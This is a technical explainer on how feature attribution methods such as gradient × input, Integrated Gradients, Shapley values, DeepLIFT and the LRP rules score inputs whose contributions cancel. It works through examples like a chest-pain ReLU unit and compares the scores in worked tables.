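# Cancelling input contributions and how attribution methods report them

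## Attribution scores, reference inputs and the methods compared

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They take the model and one case, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and give each input (each pixel or symptom) an attribution score, a number for its share in the output. Inputs with positive scores pushed the output up, and those with negative scores pushed it down.

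Attribution methods can miss the effects of two inputs that push the output in opposite directions. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates the risk of a heart attack from a patient's symptoms. Chest pain raises the estimate, but pain that gets worse with breathing and movement makes a cardiac cause much less likely and cancels the increase. For a patient with both symptoms, the output stays near zero, and methods that use the slope of the output give both symptoms a score of zero. A patient with no symptoms would get the same scores. A doctor who read them would conclude that neither symptom had mattered, even when the second had cancelled the effect of the first inside the model.

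### Reference inputs and completeness

An attribution score always depends on a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind a situation without that cause. A network has no setting for "absent", so the user supplies a second, neutral input to represent absence. Many papers call this reference input the baseline. It is usually a black image for object recognition and a row of zeros for most tabular data.

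A reference input of all zeros does not suit every problem. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) worked with DNA, which has no neutral sequence of letters. They used the background frequencies of the four letters as the reference, or used several shuffled versions of the original sequence as references and averaged the scores. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against.

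The choice of reference input changes the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (one of the methods below) gives each input ½. With the reference (1, 0), the first input has the same value at both points, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct for their reference inputs. From here on, f is the model, x is the actual input and r is the reference input.

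Most attribution methods are designed to produce scores that sum to the output minus the output at the reference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d = f(x) − f(r)

Here d is the number of inputs and sᵢ is the score of input i. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, and researchers who work on Shapley values call it efficiency or local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a sanity check that a method has accounted for the whole output. This check matters when the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium.

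If only one input differs from its reference, completeness requires that input's score to equal the entire change in the output. If two inputs differ, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores. Suppose that both inputs have changed and the output has not. Then s₁ + s₂ = 0, and the pairs (0, 0), (+1, −1) and (+100, −100) all satisfy the equation. The first pair would hide any conflict between the inputs, and the last could exaggerate it a hundredfold. Choosing between the pairs requires knowing how far the output moves when only one of the two inputs leaves its reference. This depends on f(x₁, r₂) and f(r₁, x₂), which do not appear in the completeness equation.

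### Units, slopes and three formulas

Many of the cases depend on how a single unit in a neural network computes its output. The unit multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation, z. The unit then applies a fixed function to z, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. Two inputs that cancel in the pre-activation can therefore leave both the unit's output and the ReLU's slope at zero, as in the chest-pain unit.

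The simplest method that uses slopes is gradient × input. It takes the slope of the output with respect to an input, at the actual input, and multiplies it by the input's value:

gradient × input for input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

The formula contains no r, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly uses a reference of zeros. The scores do not satisfy completeness in general, because the slope at x does not show how the function changed between the reference and x. One example is the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue against plain gradients. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is 0, although the output has risen by 1.

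Integrated Gradients fixes this. *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares the two formulas. Gradient × input uses only the slope at x, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the straight line from r to x and multiplies the average by the change in the input.

Integrated Gradients for input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

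The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In the example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output (our calculation). Completeness holds generally for this method, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice a sum over small steps replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 50 steps more than enough to come within 5% of it.

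The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who ran it up. Carried over to models, the procedure starts with all inputs at their reference values and switches them to their actual values one at a time, in random order. The score of an input is the average, over all orders, of the change in the output at the moment of its switch. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the general formula:

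φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output with the inputs in S at their actual values and all others at their reference values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of the inputs.

With two inputs only two orders exist. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write out the result:

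φ₁ = ½[f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching the first input from r₁ to x₁ before the second input switches, and the second bracket is the effect of switching it afterwards. The formula for φ₂ swaps the two inputs. In the sum φ₁ + φ₂, the mixed terms f(x₁, r₂) and f(r₁, x₂) cancel, leaving f(x) − f(r).

Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from versions that fill in the missing inputs from data. In one of their examples, a model computes y² and doesn't use its other input, x. In their small data set, x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. The version that averages over matching data splits the credit for the output of 25 equally between x and y, because each value determines the other, whereas Baseline Shapley gives x zero. The calculations below use Baseline Shapley values unless otherwise stated.

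For two inputs, the reference input r and the actual input x are opposite corners of a rectangle. The Shapley value uses the output at all four corners, Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along the diagonal from r to x, and gradient × input uses only the slope at x. If the two inputs cancel along the diagonal and at x, but each would have an effect by itself, those separate effects appear at the other two corners, which only the Shapley value uses.

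### An example without cancellation

The three methods can agree exactly when no contributions cancel. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with input x = (2, 1) and reference r = (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 7. Our calculation follows.

For gradient × input, the slopes are 2 and 3, so the scores are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 3 = 3. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because the slopes are constant along the line, so their averages are also 2 and 3. For the Shapley value, x₁ adds f(2, 0) − f(0, 0) = 4 if it switches first and f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 7 − 3 = 4 if it switches second, for an average of 4. The second input adds 3 in either order.

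Feng and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on every additive model, meaning a sum of differentiable functions that each take one input. Gradient × input matches them only if the model is also linear and the reference is zero. The table, which we again calculated ourselves, adds two models for which this agreement fails partly or completely. Each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂, in that order, with (0, 0) as the reference.

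| Model and input | Change in output | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 1) | 7 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| x₁² + 3x₂ at (2, 1) | 7 | 8, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| x₁x₂² at (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 2 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |

In the second row, gradient × input gives too high a score because the square is steepest at the end of the line. The last model is a special case of one that Feng and colleagues use to show that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores. Neither input has any effect without the other, so the Shapley value splits the credit evenly, while Integrated Gradients gives x₂ twice as much as x₁ because x₂ enters as a square. Both pairs of scores sum to 1. Methods can thus divide an output differently even when every effect is positive, and not every difference in the later cases is due to cancellation.

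### Methods that work through the layers

The remaining methods need access to the inside of the network. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as redistributing the output value backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation on the reference input and passes the differences backwards. CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), by Dejl and colleagues, returns a positive and a negative score for each input.

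Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP and DeepLIFT because these methods may give different scores for two networks that compute the same function with different internal connections. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for both, since it uses only the function's gradients. For most purposes this looks like a clear advantage, though Integrated Gradients can miss effects that cancel inside a network and leave no trace in the function.

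### Cancellation between inputs and within an input

The chest-pain model shows cancellation between inputs, where two inputs push the same quantity in opposite directions. Cancellation within an input occurs when a single input has a positive and a negative effect that sum to little or nothing. Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) call such an input "controversial" in *CAFE*.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates cancellation with a toy network that has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. One input reaches the output both directly and through the hidden unit. Over part of the input range, the direct path lowers the output and the path through the hidden unit raises it by the same amount. In that range, the input's total score is zero even though the input is active and both of its paths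 carry a signal.

When two inputs cancel each other, a method can satisfy completeness by giving them scores of +1 and −1, which makes the conflict visible. When only one input has changed and the output has not, completeness forces that input's score to be zero under any rule that gives it a single signed number. Showing the conflict in this case requires two numbers for the input or a separate score for each path.

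It is debatable whether the zero is a mistake. If an input's two paths cancel at every value, the function does not depend on that input, and a score of zero describes the function correctly. But it describes the network poorly, because the network carries the input along two paths and would behave differently if either one broke. The case for a zero is weaker where the paths cancel only at certain values. The function x(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but reaches ¼ in between. Against a reference of 0, Integrated Gradients gives x = 1 a score of zero, because the positive slopes on the first half of the interval offset the negative slopes on the second (our calculation).

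Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, state that Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any input on which the function does not depend, and that the Shapley value has a corresponding guarantee. They also state that a zero score from either method does not prove that the function does not depend on the input. The slopes along the line can cancel, and so can the effects that the Shapley value averages, if an input raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others. They add, about a causal version of the Shapley value, that this limits what a zero score can prove but does not show how common cancellation is in applications.

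It is hard to establish directly on a large network how common cancellation is and how each method handles it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a problem with the method from a problem with the model. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses small hand-built networks, each with a single known behaviour, like unit tests in software engineering. An odd score on such a network points to a problem with the method. The cases below start with a linear unit that subtracts one input from another, move through single ReLU units and small networks to a benchmark, and end with trained networks, for which nobody has a list of the correct scores.

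## A difference of two equal terms, and layer-wise relevance propagation

The simplest cancellation between inputs occurs in a linear unit that subtracts one input from the other:

y = x₁ − x₂

The output is 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), so completeness requires only that the two scores sum to zero. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and moving x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers it by 1, regardless of the other input's value. The accurate scores are therefore (+1, −1).

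By our calculation, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all return this pair, as expected for a linear model with a reference of zero. The slopes are +1 and −1 everywhere, both inputs equal 1, and neither input's effect depends on which one changes from 0 to 1 first.

DeepLIFT also gives contributions of 1 and −1 under both its Rescale and RevealCancel rules, which differ only at nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. At a linear unit, DeepLIFT multiplies each input's change from its reference by a multiplier. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, shows that this multiplier is the weight, so the contributions are 1 × 1 and −1 × 1. Shrikumar and colleagues chose multipliers to avoid numerical problems when a unit's total change is small. Here the total change is 0, and computing each input's share of it would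 mean dividing by zero.

These methods therefore still show both inputs' contributions when the model is only a linear difference. Ancona and colleagues note that all the signed methods they compare give identical scores on a linear model. They include a version of LRP by assuming that a small constant in its formula is negligible. That assumption fails when two terms cancel exactly, and the LRP scores then depend on which rule the user chooses.

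### How LRP passes the output back

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to explain image classifiers. In their setting a positive output means that the classifier has found the object it looks for, a negative output means that it has not, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. They wanted a score for each pixel, positive for evidence that the object is present and negative for evidence against. The user supplies no reference input. The procedure has four steps:

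1. Run the network on the input and record the activation of every unit.
2. Set the relevance of the output unit equal to the output value, f(x).
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. Bach and colleagues call each portion a message. The messages from a unit must sum to its relevance.
4. Add up the messages that arrive at each unit of the layer below to get that unit's relevance, then repeat from step 3 until the inputs are reached.

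If every message obeys the condition in step 3, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the input scores sum to f(x). This is called conservation in the LRP literature. It is the same as completeness when the output at the reference is zero.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints, which many different formulas satisfy, and they warn that conservation alone does not make scores meaningful. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's output among its terms in proportion to their absolute sizes. The scores sum to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output. For the difference 1 − 0.9, this scheme would give scores of about 0.053 and 0.047, as if both inputs had raised the output (our calculation).

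They also observe that in a purely linear network the terms themselves can serve as messages. For y = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the terms are +1 and −1, which are the accurate scores. LRP has difficulty at exact cancellation because of the ratios it uses to handle nonlinear networks.

### Four rules for dividing relevance

In all the rules, the contribution of unit i to unit j is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, the activation of unit i times the weight between the two units. Unit j has pre-activation zⱼ and relevance Rⱼ, and Rᵢ←ⱼ is the message from unit j to unit i.

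The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to contribution:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

An input that contributed 30% of the pre-activation zⱼ receives 30% of the relevance, and one whose contribution is opposite in sign to zⱼ receives relevance opposite in sign to the neuron's. The rule treats positive and negative contributions equally, but its messages can grow without limit as zⱼ approaches zero.

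The ε rule adds a small positive constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ ≥ 0

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ < 0

The constant keeps the messages bounded but loses some relevance. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, say its purpose is to absorb relevance when the contributions to a unit are "weak or contradictory". Conflicting inputs make contradictory contributions, so this rule reduces their scores by design.

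The αβ rule, also from Bach and colleagues, is an alternative that stabilises the ratios without losing relevance to a constant. It handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zᵢⱼ⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the corresponding totals. The user chooses α and β to set how much weight negative evidence receives. Common choices are α = 2, β = 1 and α = 1, β = 0, and the second ignores negative contributions. The original paper writes the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 in the later notation corresponds to α = 2, β = −1 there.

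The γ rule comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It keeps a single ratio but increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

With γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. As γ grows, it approaches the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so γ controls how strongly the rule favors positive contributions over negative ones.

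### The rules applied to the difference

At (1, 1), the contributions are +1 and −1, so the pre-activation and the starting relevance are both 0. LRP-0 is undefined there because it computes (1/0) × 0. At nearby points where the output is not zero, the output cancels from the formula and the scores are x₁ and −x₂, which approach +1 and −1 as the point approaches (1, 1). The ε, αβ and γ rules have nonzero denominators at (1, 1), so they multiply finite shares by zero relevance and return (0, 0).

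The following table adds a point on each side of the exact cancellation. We calculated all of its entries, and each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂.

| Rule | (1, 1), output 0 | (1, 0.9), output 0.1 | (1, 1.1), output −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | undefined; limit 1, −1 | 1, −0.9 | 1, −1.1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.45 | 0.5, −0.55 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0, 0 | 0.2, −0.1 | −0.2, 0.1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | −0.1, 0 |
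| γ = 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.36, −0.26 | −0.83, 0.73 |

At (1, 0.9), five versions of LRP give x₁ scores between 0.1 and 1. A statement that LRP found a conflict, or found none, is therefore of little use unless it includes the rule and its constants.

The ε rule halves both scores at (1, 0.9) because ε is as large as the output, so half of the relevance is lost. With ε = 0.001, the scores would be 0.990 and −0.891, close to those of LRP-0. At (1, 1), any ε, even 10⁻¹⁶, gives (0, 0) because the relevance to be distributed is already zero.

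With one positive and one negative contribution, the αβ rule's scores depend only on the output, because x₁ receives α times the output and x₂ receives −β times the output. With α = 2 and β = 1, the differences 0.2 − 0.1, 1 − 0.9 and 1000 − 999.9 all produce the scores (0.2, −0.1), which are accurate only for the first (our calculation). The score of x₁ also depends on x₂, although the effect of x₁ on the function does not. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove a related result for nonlinear units, where the αβ rule gives inputs with positive contributions part of the joint effects that arise only among inputs with negative contributions, and vice versa.

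The last column of the table shows a more serious error. When the output is negative, the αβ and γ rules give x₁ a negative score, although it raised the output. The starting relevance is negative, and these rules pass most of it to the positive contributions. A hidden ReLU unit does not produce this error, because a negative pre-activation gives it an output of zero and no relevance to pass on. The error can arise at a linear output unit, but people usually apply LRP-0 or the ε rule there, and both keep the signs right.

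The αβ rule can also divide by zero. At (1, 0) there is no negative contribution, so with β = 1 the second ratio is 0/0. If the software treats that term as zero, x₁ receives a score of 2 for an output of 1 (our calculation). *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that the rule was quite unstable for β ≠ 0 when many inputs or weights were zero, and its experiments use a stabilised rule with ε = 10⁻¹⁶ instead.

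### The reference points behind the rules

LRP does not require a reference input, but several of its rules imply one. Samek, Arras and colleagues explain this in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* through deep Taylor decomposition, which treats each step of LRP as a comparison between the values entering a unit and a set of reference values. The score of each input is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its reference value.

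For LRP-0, the comparison point is the origin, so its scores match those of the methods with a reference of (0, 0). For the ε rule, it is the actual input scaled by ε / (y + ε), where y is the unit's output. At (1, 0.9) with ε = 0.1, this factor is ½, so the comparison point is (0.5, 0.45). The inputs exceed it by 0.5 and 0.45, and multiplying these differences by the weights +1 and −1 gives the scores 0.5 and −0.45 (our calculation).

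The γ rule uses a point where the unit's output is zero. We calculate that this point is about (0.64, 0.64) with γ = 0.25, and (0.9, 0.9) in the limit of α = 1, β = 0. The input differs from (0.9, 0.9) only in x₁, which is 0.1 higher. The rule with α = 2, β = 1 has no such interpretation.

This explains the zeros at (1, 1). The output there is already zero, so the γ rule's comparison point is the input itself. The ε rule's scaling factor is ε/ε = 1, which gives the same point. Both rules therefore compare the input with itself, and every score is zero. At (1, 0.9) the comparison points lie partway towards the input, where much of the conflict is already present, so the scores cover only what remains.

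Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Bach and colleagues wanted to find what moves a classifier away from its point of greatest uncertainty. For that, (0.1, 0) is a defensible answer at (1, 0.9), since x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.1 and that difference determines the output. But it is a poor account of what each input did, because x₂ cancelled nine tenths of x₁'s contribution but receives a score of zero.

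### When LRP-0 equals gradient × input

On networks of ReLU units, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues prove this in their 2016 paper by following the relevance through two layers. Let input i feed several hidden units j, which feed one output unit k. The relevance that reaches the input is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) × (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) × aₖ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ

where aⱼ and aₖ are activations and the sum runs over the active hidden units. For an active ReLU the pre-activation and the activation are equal, so each activation appears once above a fraction line and once below, and cancels. The remaining sum is the slope of the output with respect to the input. An inactive unit has a relevance of zero under LRP-0 and a slope of zero under gradient × input, so it contributes nothing to either score. Longer chains of layers cancel in the same way.

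The proof requires the stabiliser to be absent or negligible. Deng and colleagues obtain the same equality for the ε rule, but it holds only as ε approaches zero. Otherwise the two methods can differ widely, as the table shows. At (1, 0.9), gradient × input gives (1, −0.9), while the ε rule with ε = 0.1 gives half those values.

The equality also depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP with a negligible stabiliser replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is the same as the slope: 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. For tanh, which levels off for large inputs, the ratio at an input of 1 is about 0.76, while the slope is about 0.42 (our calculation). If the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax, which turn raw outputs into probabilities, the equality applies to the value before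 that step.

Biases must also appear in the denominators. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) outputs 0.5 at (1, 1). With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 gives (1/0.5) × 0.5 = 1 and (−1/0.5) × 0.5 = −1, the same scores as gradient × input (our calculation). These sum to 0, and the remaining relevance of 0.5 goes to the bias. Without the bias, the denominator would be zero while the relevance was still 0.5, so the scores would be infinite.

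Bach and colleagues allow users to redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. In this example, an equal split changes the scores to 1.25 and −0.75. They sum to the output of 0.5, as conservation requires, but no longer to the change in output from the reference (0, 0), which is 0 because the output there is also 0.5 (our calculation). An equal split would also give relevance to an input that the unit does not use.

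Because LRP-0 and gradient × input give the same attributions in a ReLU network, LRP-0 also misses any conflict between cancelling contributions that gradient × input misses.

### Why practitioners damp negative contributions

LRP-0 represents the linear difference most accurately, but practitioners seldom use it throughout a deep network. Samek and colleagues recommend it only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image classifier, mainly because it is noisy. In deep networks, the slope can change erratically between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. LRP-0 has the same problem because it follows the gradient closely.

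Another reason to favour positive contributions is that doing so assigns relevance to groups of pixels. Samek and colleagues consider this more practical than identifying each pixel's separate positive or negative effect, which they find difficult in an image classifier with many stacked convolutional layers, which look for patterns in small patches. They suggest the ε rule for the upper layers and the γ or αβ rule for the convolutional layers below. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they propose starting with α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer, partly because this leaves no constant to tune.

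Experiments by Ancona and colleagues give some support both for keeping negative scores and for discarding them. They removed inputs one by one in the order of their scores and watched the output. In most tests, removing inputs with negative scores made the output rise, so those scores did identify evidence against the output. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of an input's effect. Discarding negative scores may therefore remove mostly noise when the model is like Inception V3, but with a small model most of what is lost may be useful information.

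The appearance of the heatmaps influenced early choices of rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that α = 2, β = 1 had been shown to produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", and presents α = 1, β = 0 as an alternative with links to other methods. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) observes that the practice of choosing a rule for each layer had been based only on human observation. It reports the first measurements of how well this practice works, on networks that detect objects in images, and the results support varying the rule by layer. The best rule still depends on the task. Samek and colleagues find that α = 1, β = 0 is not selective enough on a typical image classifier, but they use it for a model that answers questions about pictures, because it had scored better on that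 task than a mixture of the αβ and ε rules.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) applies the α = 1, β = 0 rule, which ignores negative contributions, to VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The heatmaps for two different outputs, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", are almost identical. A pixel that supports the cat should often count against the dog, which is hard to show without negative evidence. The paper also tests explanations by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change.

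In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) give a mathematical reason for LRP's low sensitivity to such tests, and they regard the underlying property as a strength. They derive limits on the size of the scores relative to the output. For the αβ rule, these limits depend on β and the number of layers, but not on the size of the weights. With β = 0, each score is always between 0 and 1 as a fraction of the output. By contrast, in the example at (1, 0.9), LRP-0 gives x₁ ten times the output and x₂ minus nine times the output (our calculation). Bounded scores help researchers who average explanations over many altered copies of an image, because they need fewer copies to guarantee a stable average. The same bound prevents the scores from showing that two large contributions have produced a small output.

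Recent work has not settled on one rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticises the existing variants because users must adjust the constants or mix the rules for each dataset. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the ε rule, a rule for positive contributions only, the γ rule and the αβ rule on the same trained network, so any difference between the explanations must come from the rule.

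LRP is also used on transformers, the networks behind most language models. *AttnLRP* (2024) extends it to attention layers, which determine how much each part of a text draws on the others, and takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. In tests on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, it gave more faithful explanations than the alternatives. Faithfulness here means agreement with the model's behaviour as a whole, so a method can score well on it while understating how strongly some inputs oppose each other.

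Binder and colleagues report that the γ rule has also recently given highly faithful explanations for transformers and for Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. They note that its denominator can approach zero when γ is too small, so their bounds assume a γ above 1 that is large enough to limit negative contributions. In the difference 1 − 0.9, γ = 4 meets their condition and gives scores of about 0.12 and −0.02 (our calculation). These scores are stable and sum to the output, but the score for x₁ is only about an eighth of what x₁ added, and the score for x₂ is about a fortieth of what x₂ subtracted.

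## A ReLU unit switched off by an opposing input

Gradient × input gives accurate scores for a linear difference, but a ReLU placed after the difference can turn both scores into zeros. Dejl and colleagues show this with the unit behind their chest-pain example:

y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means the pain gets worse with breathing and movement. For a patient with both, at (1, 1), the pre-activation is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The output at the reference (0, 0) is also 0. With chest pain alone, at (1, 0), the output would be 0.9.

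The weight is 0.9 so that the pre-activation is −0.1, where the ReLU's slope is always 0. If the two weights were equal in magnitude, the pre-activation would be exactly 0, where the ReLU has a kink and its slope depends on a software convention.

### Four methods that return zeros

All the calculations in this part are ours, and they use the reference (0, 0) where a method needs one.

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. This slope is the ReLU's slope times the input's weight, which is 0 × 0.9 = 0 for x₁ and 0 × (−1) = 0 for x₂. Both inputs are 1, so the scores are (0, 0).

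LRP-0 begins with a relevance equal to the output, which is 0. The shares are well defined this time because the pre-activation is −0.1, not 0. They are 0.9/(−0.1) = −9 for x₁ and −1/(−0.1) = 10 for x₂. Multiplying both by the relevance of 0 again gives scores of (0, 0). The ε, αβ and γ rules also give (0, 0) because they redistribute the same zero relevance.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies every contribution to a nonlinear function's input by the same ratio, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. For this ReLU the ratio is (0 − 0)/(−0.1 − 0) = 0, so the positive contribution of 0.9 and the negative contribution of −1 both become 0.

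Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the point (α, α) the pre-activation is 0.9α − α = −0.1α, which is negative for every α above 0. The unit is therefore off everywhere on the line except at the starting point, which has no effect on the integral. The average slopes are 0, so the scores are (0, 0).

These methods fail together because they can all reduce to gradient × input. LRP-0 does so on ReLU networks, and Dejl and colleagues note that DeepLIFT does too if the network has no biases and the reference is zero. By our calculation, Integrated Gradients gives the same result under those conditions. Without biases, multiplying all the inputs by a positive factor multiplies every pre-activation by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input, and the average gradient along that line equals the gradient at the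 input.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input can disagree when the unit has a bias. Adding a bias of 0.02 makes the pre-activation 0.02 − 0.1α along the line, which is positive for the first fifth of the line. Integrated Gradients then gives (0.18, −0.20), while gradient × input still gives (0, 0) (our calculation). Integrated Gradients also depends on the reference. Without the bias, if the reference is (1, 0), a patient with chest pain alone, only x₂ changes, and Integrated Gradients attributes the whole fall of −0.9 to it.

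Slopes also fail on functions that level off, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sarpong and Commey call saturation. In that case, completeness requires the Integrated Gradients attributions to sum to the rise in the output. With the switched-off ReLU, the output doesn't change, so attributions of (0, 0) satisfy completeness.

The zeros correctly describe the effect of small changes, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ falls below 0.9 or x₁ rises above about 1.11. But a symptom is either present or absent, so a small change in an input has no clear meaning for this patient.

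### The Shapley values

The Shapley value needs the output at all four corners of the rectangle:

- f(0, 0) = 0
- f(1, 0) = 0.9
- f(0, 1) = 0, because the pre-activation is −1
- f(1, 1) = 0

The table gives the change in the output as each input switches, for both orders (our calculation).

| Order | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 0 | 0 |
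| Average (Shapley value) | +0.45 | −0.45 |

If x₁ switches first, it opens the unit and raises the output to 0.9, and x₂ then closes the unit and brings the output back to 0. If x₂ switches first, it lowers the pre-activation to −1 but leaves the output at 0, and x₁ is then too weak to open the unit. Each input therefore changes the output in only one of the two orders, and averaging over the orders gives 0.45 for x₁ and −0.45 for x₂. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule returns the same pair here.

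*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites earlier theoretical and experimental work in which Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and similar methods behaved like gradient × input on deep ReLU networks. It extends the result to any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and a sensitivity condition. Such a method's scores equal gradient × input plus a remainder, which is small only if the model is smooth enough. A ReLU is not smooth at its kink, and for this unit's Shapley values the remainder is the whole score.

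Sundararajan and colleagues describe the Shapley value in terms of paths, which makes it easier to compare with Integrated Gradients. Any path from the reference to the input gives each input a score, which is the sum of the effects of that input's movements along the path. Integrated Gradients uses the straight diagonal. Each order of switching the inputs also gives a path, along the edges of the rectangle, and the Shapley value is the average of the scores from all such paths.

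For this unit, every path on which neither input moves backwards gives scores of the form (a, −a), with a between 0 and 0.9 (our calculation). The value of a is 0.9 times the part of x₁'s movement that happens while the unit is on. The diagonal path gives a = 0, and the path that moves x₁ first gives a = 0.9. All of these pairs satisfy completeness.

### Removing one input at a time

A common and simpler test is to reset one input to its reference value, keep the others at their actual values, and see how the output changes. Resetting x₂ raises the output from 0 to 0.9, while resetting x₁ leaves it at 0. If each score is the effect of an input's presence on the output, the scores for (x₁, x₂) are (0, −0.9) (our calculation).

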